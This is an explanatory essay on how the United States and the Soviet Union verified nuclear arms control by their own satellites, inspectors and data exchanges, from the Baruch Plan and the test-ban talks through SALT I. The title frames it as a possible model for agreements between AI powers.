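# Arms control verified by the rivals themselves: satellites, exchanged inspectors and data from SALT to START, and whether AI powers could do the same

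## How arms control agreements are checked, and by whom

Arms control means limiting, reducing or banning particular weapons by agreement between the states that own them. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating such agreements about their nuclear forces in the late 1960s, and the United States and Russia continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Each government monitored the other and judged for itself whether the other was complying, and no international agency checked either side.

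When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, President Nixon told his chief negotiator that limiting strategic arms was in the mutual interest of the United States and the Soviet Union (*Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith*, 1969). But a state that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly exceeds it may end up worse off than with no agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) treats the situation as either a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, or an assurance game with little trust, in which each side prefers to comply if it can count on the other to do the same. In both cases, weak checking gives a would-be cheat less to fear, gives an honest party a reason to cheat first before it falls behind, and lets secret programmes continue because nobody has noticed them.

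The main agreements, by year of signature or adoption, are these:

- 1972: SALT I, which consists of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.
- 1979: SALT II, which never entered into force.
- 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which collapsed in 2019.
- 1991: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which expired in December 2009.
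- 1996: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which many states have joined but which is not yet in force.
- 2010: New START, in force from February 2011.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, calls it the last binding framework for transparency about the American and Russian strategic arsenals. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, traces the decline of verification back through the end of the INF Treaty to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

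### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does. Verification means judging from that information whether the party keeps the agreement. Enforcement is what the other side does about a breach. Many authors use "verification" to include monitoring, which matters only when the question is who performs each task.

*Verification*, the opening chapter of Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example of how one task leads to the next. A satellite sensor picks up what looks like the flash of a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Analysts compare it with weather, seismic and radiological records, since a single instrument rarely settles the matter, and they usually arrive at a probability that it was a test. Officials must then decide whether to treat the event as a violation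 and how much it matters. Krass thought people would agree fairly easily on what the evidence was, but much less easily on what it meant.

In the Cold War treaties, the two governments did all of this themselves. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, note that the treaties created no autonomous organisation to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the terms. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's forces with their own satellites and radars. Each government also judged for itself whether the other was complying. According to a 1976 White House paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the United States had set up its own Verification Panel before the SALT negotiations began. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress,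 describes the final judgement as political rather than technical, because treaty language can be vague and some uncertainty nearly always remains after the analysis.

The treaties provided very little enforcement. A government that believed it had found a breach could ask for an explanation, demand a correction, adjust its own forces to cancel the advantage, or leave the treaty. Some Americans thought weak enforcement was a more serious problem than detection. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing because it lacked either the military means or the political will.

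### Three kinds of inspector

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts treaty inspectors into three types: the parties themselves, a body the treaty creates, and an existing outside body.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union did the inspections themselves, sending officials to each other's missile sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, assigned inspections to an existing body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

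A third-party inspectorate, an international body whose own staff check on behalf of all the parties, can leave some of the checking to states. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) notes that the IAEA verifies a state's safeguards agreement, the rules that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, while the member states together assess whether that state complies with the treaty as a whole. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors also rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services when they look for secret facilities.

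### The tools

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own instruments for watching another state from outside its territory, such as photographic satellites, radars and listening antennas. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes the phrase as a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. It entered treaty language in 1972 and, according to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a later chapter of Krass's book, neither SALT I nor SALT II defined it. States would operate these instruments even without a treaty, because they also use the photographs for ordinary military intelligence. A treaty can protect NTM by having the parties promise not to interfere with each other's instruments or hide from them what the treaty limits. The method works best on large objects in the open, such as a missile silo under construction.

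On-site inspection sends inspectors from the other party or an international body to a place the treaty covers, either for a short visit or to staff a permanent post outside a factory gate. Diplomats traditionally call this "intrusive" and satellites "non-intrusive", which Krass, writing for SIPRI, found odd. By the same logic, he wrote, one could photograph a man's house from the air, monitor his telephone and post, and question his visitors as they left, all without intruding on him. Still, inspectors on site can measure an object under a roof, and they may learn things unrelated to the treaty. Soviet leaders objected to inspection as espionage for decades, but Americans had reservations too. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

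In a data exchange, each party regularly declares the number, type and location of its treaty-limited items, the objects that the treaty counts, caps or bans. A party can submit a false list, but even a false list gives the other side specific claims to check. Without a list, a photograph of a missile in a forest shows only that the missile exists. If the owner has submitted a list that is supposed to cover every missile, and the forest is not on it, the same photograph is a reason to suspect a violation. Agreeing on the numbers can be hard. SIPRI records that the talks in Vienna on cutting troops in Europe stalled for years partly because the two sides could not agree on a common set of figures.

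A consultative commission is a standing body of the parties' own delegates that discusses doubts about compliance in private. SALT I had the Standing Consultative Commission, and the INF Treaty, START I and New START each had an equivalent under another name. The commissions cannot rule against any party. Most of their business is technical, and an explanation or a change of procedure usually settles the matter. Podvig and Woolf credit the commissions with finding technical solutions that allowed political leaders to end larger disputes, though this worked best when both governments wanted to avoid a quarrel.

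### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can carry a nuclear weapon more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is a similar weapon fired from the sea. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or heavy vehicle from which a missile is fired. The warhead is the part that explodes, and it travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. "Deployed" usually means ready to be launched, so a warhead in a warehouse does not count.

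A missile can carry several warheads, which are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) if each can be sent to a different target. The American MX missile carried ten. MIRVs made treaties harder to check because a satellite can photograph a silo but cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules, which assign a number to something that nobody can observe directly.

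Throw-weight is the combined weight of what a missile carries at its front end: the warheads, the guidance system, the stage that releases the warheads, and any decoys. It mattered to negotiators because a missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or bigger ones, but they could not weigh Soviet missiles directly. Krass's book for SIPRI used the SALT II limit on changes in throw-weight to show how uncertain the evidence might be. The treaty forbade increasing a modified missile's throw-weight by more than 5 per cent, but the available instruments might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence.

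### How much evidence is enough

If proof is often out of reach, governments need a rule for deciding when checking is good enough. In the 1970s the American rule was "adequate" verification. The psychologist Thomas Milburn and the political scientist Kenneth Watman explained it clearly in *SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper written for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. They argued that verification has no value apart from the treaty it protects. Each side needs a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. Neither needs evidence that would satisfy a court, because no impartial judge has power over them.

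Nixon had already spoken of adequate verification in his instructions to the SALT delegation. In June 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reported the Carter administration's position that some cheating might go undetected, but that the United States would discover anything large enough to alter the nuclear balance in time to respond. A militarily significant violation is therefore cheating large enough to change the balance of power before the other side can respond. This definition depends on time as well as size, so a hidden force that would matter in ten years is less alarming if the other side can expect to find it within two years.

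Milburn and Watman supported their argument with a calculation. A new strategic weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they thought the United States could observe something of every stage except research. If the chance of catching the Soviet Union at each of the other four stages were only one half, which they considered much too low, the chance of missing all four would be (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the four chances are independent, and they may not be. A government with a good method of concealment would presumably use it at every stage, which would make the weapon more likely to go undetected. Milburn and Watman also estimated that a major weapon takes ten years or more to go from research to deployment, which leaves a long time to notice something.

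Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the same case to the Senate. He described a "double bind" in which cheating small enough to stay hidden would be too small to matter, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. When a senator objected to the word "adequately" by asking how Mrs Brown would feel about an adequately faithful husband, Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative.

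The senator had a point, at least about politics. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Krass's chapter on these disputes, describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material. The proposal counted verification as adequate if it could reveal secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That rate, 1 per cent of the stockpile a year, was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. The secret material might not upset the military balance, since turning it into a usable force would take much more work, but Brown himself doubted that any president could defend such a figure in public.

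Other critics rejected the emphasis on military significance, arguing that small violations test a rival's resolve and show whether its promises can be trusted. The Reagan administration took up part of this argument in the 1980s and replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, meaning that the United States should also be able to detect lesser violations that called for a political response. The change seems to have made less difference than its supporters hoped. When Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised high but not perfect confidence that the United States would detect some sign if the Soviet Union fielded a militarily meaningful force for any length of time. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the two standards were quite similar in practice.

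States have good reasons not to try to catch every violation. More sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms, and each one takes up analysts' time and can damage relations even after an innocent explanation is found. No amount of monitoring can prove that a state is hiding nothing. Amrom Katz, a sceptic about SALT, liked to say that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which is true by definition and would be equally true of a country that had hidden nothing.

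Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that it should fall as arsenals shrink. Ten secret weapons hardly matter beside a declared force of 5,000 but might matter a great deal beside a force of 50, so deeper cuts would need more inspection. In SIPRI's book, Krass accepted this logic for some numerical limits but thought it failed as a general rule. He pointed out that arsenals grew after 1961, so by Wiesner's reasoning the demand for inspection should have eased, but it became more stringent. Krass suspected that distrust between the two governments mattered more than the number of weapons, and that Wiesner had gone wrong by treating that distrust as constant.

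## International inspectorates proposed from 1946 to 1963

Before the United States and the Soviet Union settled on monitoring each other, they twice negotiated over an international body that would police nuclear activity from inside their territory. The 1946 talks covered all atomic energy and the talks that began in 1958 covered only nuclear tests, but neither produced an inspectorate. Diplomats argued publicly and at length about inspectors, but each government also had other reasons to avoid an agreement, so it is unclear how much the dispute over inspectors contributed to the failures.

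### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb. The American proposal began with a panel of consultants whose physicist was Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the panel relied less on inspection than on having an international authority own and run the dangerous plants itself. Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their stages, so an inspector at a national plant might see nothing illegal until very late.

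President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch kept most of it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

- own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including all plants making bomb material in dangerous quantities;
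- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control;
- license and inspect everything else, such as research reactors, with a right of entry for its staff;
- hold the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that no government could deceive it by knowing more than it did.

The Authority's ownership of plants that made bomb material would simplify inspection. No one else could lawfully run such a plant, so an inspector who found someone else running one would not need to determine its purpose.

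The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its manufacturing knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch attached no dates to these steps. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, found that American delegates never became more specific during the talks. They said only that the United States would give up its weapons when working safeguards made all countries secure.

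Baruch added punishment to the plan. Lilienthal's panel had left it out and unanimously opposed it when Baruch raised it, apparently because its members thought it unworkable. They saw the plan as a way to give warning, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could go to war in the meantime. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. He wanted fixed penalties for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and he wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over those penalties.

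Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months. A system of control would follow. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. He argued that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty and that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance. He also refused to weaken the veto.

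The Soviet line on inspection softened that autumn. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that show why. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet silence on international control. He asked permission to call for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

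On 30 December the Commission voted 10-0 for the American principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). Gromyko conceded that day that an inspection body could take some decisions by majority vote, but he still refused to give up the veto over punishment. The Soviet Union could also veto the Commission's report in the Security Council, so the vote did not settle the dispute. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

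### What sank the plan

Much of the argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side implied. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war, and abolishing the veto would not have made that war easier to fight. The American delegation itself pointed out that the UN Charter already allowed self-defence against an armed attack. American officials had insisted on the veto when they helped draft the Charter, so that the Security Council could not send American forces into action without American consent. Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that Baruch's stand let the Soviet Union oppose the plan over great-power politics and avoid the substance of atomic control.

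The Soviet objection to outside management was stronger. An Authority that decided by majority vote would have run a new and militarily decisive industry on Soviet soil, and countries friendly to the United States would usually have held the majority. In the twelve-member commission, Gromyko could count on one vote besides his own.

The substantive disagreement was about who would have to take a risk first. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, and Vannevar Bush, who advised the government on the plan, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union, with its large army, in the stronger position. Soviet leaders saw the transition as requiring them to open their country and forgo a bomb while the Americans kept theirs for an unstated period. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals grew out of a wish for monopoly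 (*Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). The Lilienthal panel had conceded almost the reverse, writing that any plan of international control would probably speed the end of the American monopoly (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Which description was fairer depended on how long the transition would last, which the United States refused to specify.

The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would have rejected the plan even if the inspection terms had been milder. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway reads the careful drafting in the cables as an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and sees no sign in it that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.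 According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control.

The Soviet Union therefore gave up little by making concessions on inspection. When Soviet delegates later supplied details, they allowed periodic visits to declared plants but ruled out resident inspectors and said almost nothing about secret sites. Inspection was still a real point of dispute, because inspectors with a right to go anywhere could have found the Soviet bomb programme, and Stalin could not allow that.

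The American government did little to test its own sincerity. It never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of steps. When Gromyko made his remark about majority voting, Baruch simply moved that the Commission adopt the report. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ran from 5 to 25 years, so the United States seemed to have time to insist on its terms. In July 1946, less than a month after the talks opened, it tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Even if the Soviet Union had accepted every inspector, American leaders would still have had to name a date for destroying their bombs, and they had not agreed on one among themselves.

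### A network to listen for nuclear tests

A test ban was a much smaller request. Both sides had the bomb by the 1950s, and neither would have to give up a weapon. Public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed them towards a deal. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

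In July and August 1958, Western and Eastern scientists met in Geneva to decide whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by Scoville that the CIA later declassified, describes four methods they agreed on: listening for pressure waves in air and water, collecting radioactive debris, recording seismic waves and picking up the radio pulse from an explosion. Together these methods could detect and identify explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground explosions were harder to identify, because only seismic waves would reveal a deep one at a distance, and small earthquakes produce similar waves.

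The size of the network depended on how small an underground explosion it had to identify. Western scientists calculated that monitoring one-kiloton explosions worldwide would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. The two sides then raised the minimum explosion size to five kilotons. The West wanted 160 to 170 stations for this and the Soviet scientists wanted 130. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviet side accepted the Western figure. Each land station would need about 30 specialists and additional support staff, and about ten ships would fill gaps at sea. The experts expected this network to identify at least 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons.

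Inspectors would have to visit some of the rest, perhaps as many as 100 sites a year. They would look for new mine shafts or signs of test equipment, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. After weeks of resistance, the Soviet delegation also agreed that foreign observers could ride in a country's own aircraft on flights to collect debris over its territory. Scoville took this as strong proof that the Soviet side wanted an agreement. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or how the international organisation would decide to send inspectors.

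Those questions passed to diplomats from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, who began work in Geneva on 31 October 1958 while all three countries suspended testing. They planned a control commission of government representatives, with a single administrator to run the system. The Soviet delegation wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at each post, and a veto over inspections. In May 1959 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested getting round the veto by agreeing on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that a suspicious government could get an inspection without a vote by the commission.

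American officials had meanwhile damaged their own case. In January 1959 they announced that new data from underground tests made earthquakes and explosions much harder to tell apart than the experts had thought. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, admitted privately that the Soviet side would see this as a breach of faith. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the numbers. According to Burr and Montford, the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and the work was so secret that the mistake took several years to find.

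### The three-man council

On 21 March 1961 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, withdrew his government's agreement to a single administrator. He proposed a council of three, with one member each for the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries. It could act only if all three agreed.

The American government thought this would end independent inspection. John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, argued in a memorandum included in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* that the council would nullify the inspection system and that other Soviet demands amounted to self-inspection. He thought the Soviets wanted to drag out the talks until they could be merged with wider disarmament negotiations in July, which would leave the United States bound by a test moratorium that nobody could verify.

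He also recorded a political reason, that the Soviet Union could hardly accept a single administrator in Geneva while campaigning at the United Nations against a single Secretary-General. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, was less sure of the motive. In *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, he listed five guesses, which he called purely speculative. The Soviet government might want the Americans to break off the talks and take the blame, or to offer more on inspections and staffing. It might itself be looking for an excuse to leave. It might fear that a single administrator would set a precedent for general disarmament, or feel awkward about having accepted one.

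Beyond the manoeuvring, each side could reasonably fear bias, because whoever ran the system would have to judge which tremors looked suspicious. The United States thought it had dealt with this problem by offering parity on the control commission, with four seats for each side and three for uncommitted countries. The Soviet proposal also protected against bias, but it restored the veto in another form, since any member of the council could stop any action.

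Later events support the view that delay was at least part of the purpose. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded a 50-megaton bomb that October. According to McCloy's memorandum, American tests would take about ten weeks to prepare for existing designs and a year for major improvements. If Soviet engineers worked at roughly that pace, they were probably preparing tests while Tsarapkin was defending the council. By late 1961 the Soviet government had stopped offering any inspections and insisted that each side rely on its own instruments.

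### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union first offered three inspections a year, free of any veto, in July 1960. The United States and Britain then wanted 20, but in spring 1961 they said they might accept as few as 12. Khrushchev returned to two or three at the end of 1962. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, reported that the American figure had fallen from between 10 and 12 in January to 10 and then to seven.

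The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect one in five of the larger seismic events that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose among 100 events at random, their chance of visiting the site of one hidden explosion would be 20 per cent with 20 inspections, 7 per cent with seven and 3 per cent with three. Intelligence could improve these odds, and they would also be better if there were fewer earthquakes than the Americans believed. But a team at the right site might still find nothing. Harold Brown, then a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that on-site inspection had a "very small" probability of success.

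How an inspection worked therefore mattered at least as much as how many there were. James Goodby, an American official in the talks, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that by early 1963 American negotiators were asking their Soviet counterparts to describe what inspectors would be allowed to do, so that the two sides could then discuss numbers. The Soviet side insisted on three inspections and would discuss nothing else. Goodby thought the Americans might have gone down to five, and Kennedy was willing to consider it, but most of the negotiators doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with three.

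The gap between three and seven inspections had little technical meaning, but each inspection was politically difficult for both leaders. Khrushchev had made an offer that he disliked, and Kennedy needed a number that he could defend to the Senate. The Harvard Crimson thought the gap too small to matter to either country, but it went too far in concluding that a continued deadlock would prove the negotiators insincere.

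Khrushchev genuinely disliked inspection. He complained that Western scientists wanted to bring spies into his country, and American records lend the complaint some support. Burr and Montford show that Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A government that depends on others overestimating its strength has a motive to keep inspectors out even if it does not intend to cheat.

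American officials differed in how sincerely they wanted a test ban. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a world without a treaty was more dangerous than a treaty with imperfect checks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed tests in every environment to keep its superiority. Even a perfectly inspected ban would have stopped those tests, so doubts about verification gave them a useful second argument. In 1959 Dulles had told colleagues that the United States should keep pursuing a complete ban for public relations, even if the chance of Soviet acceptance was one in a hundred.

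### The treaty of 1963

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests. Goodby recalled that it relied more on the rivals inspecting each other, with automatic seismographs in both countries, so the dispute over a neutral administrator mattered less. The Soviet government still rejected it. The other draft banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Eisenhower had made a similar offer in 1959, which the Soviet Union had also rejected.

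The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager for a settlement, and Khrushchev finally accepted the limited version in July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The treaty created no inspectorate because each side could detect the banned explosions with its own instruments. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition on conditions that included better national monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

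Agreement came within three weeks of putting inspection aside, but the treaty also let both armed forces go on developing weapons underground. The timing therefore cannot show whether dropping inspection or allowing underground tests mattered more. The earlier bargaining is better evidence, because Khrushchev had revived an offer of inspections that he hated, and Kennedy had repeatedly lowered his demand. Both seem to have wanted a complete ban on some terms, which Stalin almost certainly did not want in 1946. Underground tests became routine, and governments did not agree on an international network to detect them until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

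## SALT I and SALT II: verification by satellites and antennas

In the late 1960s American officials came to think that they could count missile launchers without inspectors, much as they already monitored the 1963 test ban. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), by an analyst at the American think tank Rand, traces the idea to about 1965. After July 1968 the United States was privately willing to sign an agreement without close inspection, but it kept asking for inspectors until the Soviet Union flatly refused in 1970. Perry doubted that the Americans would have gone through with inspections anyway, since Soviet officers would have travelled from silo to silo looking under the nose cones of American missiles.

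The two agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 therefore relied on NTM alone. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites for defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement limited ICBM and SLBM launchers.

### Cameras, film and radio receivers

CORONA, the first successful American photographic satellite programme, returned its first film in August 1960. Each satellite dropped its film to earth in a capsule, so several days could pass before an analyst in Washington saw a picture. CORONA covered great stretches of the Soviet Union, but its photographs showed large objects such as buildings and submarines without much technical detail. From 1963 a second series, GAMBIT, photographed a small number of the sites CORONA had found, closely enough for analysts to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971,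 combined CORONA's coverage with roughly GAMBIT's sharpness.

These photographs gave American analysts considerable confidence. In a 1968 intelligence report cited by The Space Review, analysts stated that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, which they could say only if they believed a new complex would have appeared on the film. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972 that confidence in such estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the treaty.

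Photographs could not show how a missile performed, so the United States also intercepted radio signals from Soviet flight tests. These signals, called telemetry, carried measurements of how the missile was working to engineers on the ground. The United States picked them up with ground stations around the Soviet border, ships and aircraft near the end of the flight path, and, starting in 1970, a satellite called RHYOLITE. According to the Mershon Center paper, readings of fuel flow, for example, help analysts calculate a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight.

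When the SALT talks opened in 1969, American negotiators were counting on HEXAGON, a satellite that had not yet flown. The Nixon administration had cancelled it that spring to save money. A CIA official then pointed out that the American SALT proposals all relied on the wide-area photography HEXAGON was supposed to provide. Nixon restored the programme and cancelled a planned manned reconnaissance station instead.

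The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, was planning four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. It estimated that monitoring a treaty could, in the worst case, require six of each. The extra HEXAGONs, costing $96 million, would search built-up areas for mobile missile defences, and the extra GAMBITs, costing $48 million, would look more often at naval weapons. The NRO also expected to launch three to six small electronic-listening satellites a year instead of two, for another $8 million to $28 million. These additions total $152 million to $172 million, excluding larger listening satellites whose costs are still secret. A computer study that the NRO delivered in April 1972 assumed no extra launches and found that the satellites might then sometimes have to neglect targets unrelated to the treaties.

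NRO officers worried that the negotiators expected too much of the office's satellites. One wrote that its representative needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". Another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about what its systems could do. The worry was reasonable, because the analysts' confidence came from finding large missile complexes at fixed sites, and verifying a treaty could be much harder. Major General Lew Allen, who ran the office's satellite projects, gave an example in 1972. If the Soviet Union disguised a missile defence as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile, photographs would probably not expose it, and the test might involve no telemetry to intercept.

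### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

Article XII of the ABM Treaty has three clauses, which the Interim Agreement repeats almost word for word.

Under the first clause, each party uses its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", but the two governments had not agreed on what those principles allowed. A Soviet writer argued in 1960 that spying from satellites was unlawful, and the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane the same year. In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to satellite photography without explaining why. Krass, writing for SIPRI, thought the most likely reason was that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. Soviet negotiators still said in 1970 that they would distinguish permissible national means from espionage, and gave the U-2 flights as an example of espionage. According to Perry,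 the American delegation did not inquire too closely.

Early in 1972 the Americans considered adding a statement that the clause required no change in current practices. The Soviet delegation first agreed to stay silent if they did, but in February it said it would reply that the article was adequate as it stood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement, while the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement. An NRO officer thought that without a statement the Soviet Union might someday challenge the satellites or the American listening stations in other countries.

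The second clause forbids each side to interfere with NTM that the other is using in accordance with the first. Harris pointed out in *Breakout Part I*, a secret Rand draft for the American arms control agency, that this protects an instrument only while it is verifying the treaty. The same satellite also collects intelligence for fighting a war, so a government that wanted to attack it could say that it objected only to the spying. In practice, nobody can disable a camera for one purpose and leave it working for the other. Krass thought an attack in peacetime extremely unlikely because it would resemble firing on a ship in international waters.

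Neither agreement stopped the parties from developing anti-satellite weapons, so suspicions of interference were bound to arise. According to a State Department account printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing, American analysts investigated in 1975 whether the Soviet Union had been blinding satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that the satellites had been detecting large fires along broken gas pipelines.

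The third clause bans deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but it does not require changes to existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. This exemption let each side keep hiding what it already hid. Without it, a government might have had to move ordinary factory work outdoors. The clause still gave the United States grounds to complain in 1974, when Soviet concealment around strategic weapons increased substantially. By early 1975 American analysts thought the increase had stopped.

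Both governments had reasons to leave NTM undefined. Krass explains that the Americans did not want to discuss their more sensitive instruments, and that any instrument missing from an agreed list might lose its protection. American negotiators also believed the Soviet Union would reject a definition that covered listening stations in third countries, such as those in Turkey and Iran, and the United States would have rejected one that left them out. The vague phrase could also cover new instruments without a new negotiation.

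Satellites went unmentioned because the American government did not officially admit to having photographic satellites. The Kennedy administration imposed this silence in 1961, and it lasted until President Carter acknowledged the photography in 1978. In 1969 NASA suggested an openly acknowledged satellite built only for verification, but the government did not adopt the idea. Krass thought the silence probably made satellites easier for Soviet leaders to accept, but it also left American officials asking the public to trust evidence they could not show. Carter might have released photographs to help win support for SALT II, but the intelligence agencies resisted.

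### Why the treaties counted launchers

Submarines, like silos, are hard to hide during construction, and each submarine has a fixed number of missile tubes. A spare missile can be stored in an ordinary shed, and a warhead is smaller still. Sidney Graybeal, who helped prepare the American position, told the Senate that American planners had shifted in about 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because NTM could monitor launchers more easily.

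The Interim Agreement relied on this visibility. Neither side could start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 submarine launchers, but each one above 740 had to replace an older launcher. When a new submarine went to sea, American analysts could therefore look for old launchers being dismantled on land.

A limit on launchers restricts how many missiles a country can fire at once, but not how many warheads each missile carries. MIRVs were spreading, and Perry described NTM's ability to detect when several warheads had replaced a single one as "nonexistent".

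American officials had considered a ban on MIRV tests, in which one missile releases several objects in space, but their own satellites released film capsules in much the same way. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two capsules by then, and HEXAGON would carry four. In 1969 Allen, then a colonel, compared film capsules with warheads by weight, drag, propulsion, and time and place of release. He found no difference distinctive enough for the parties to verify a ban. The NRO also feared that the first HEXAGON would provoke a challenge if a change in the number of capsules was grounds for one.

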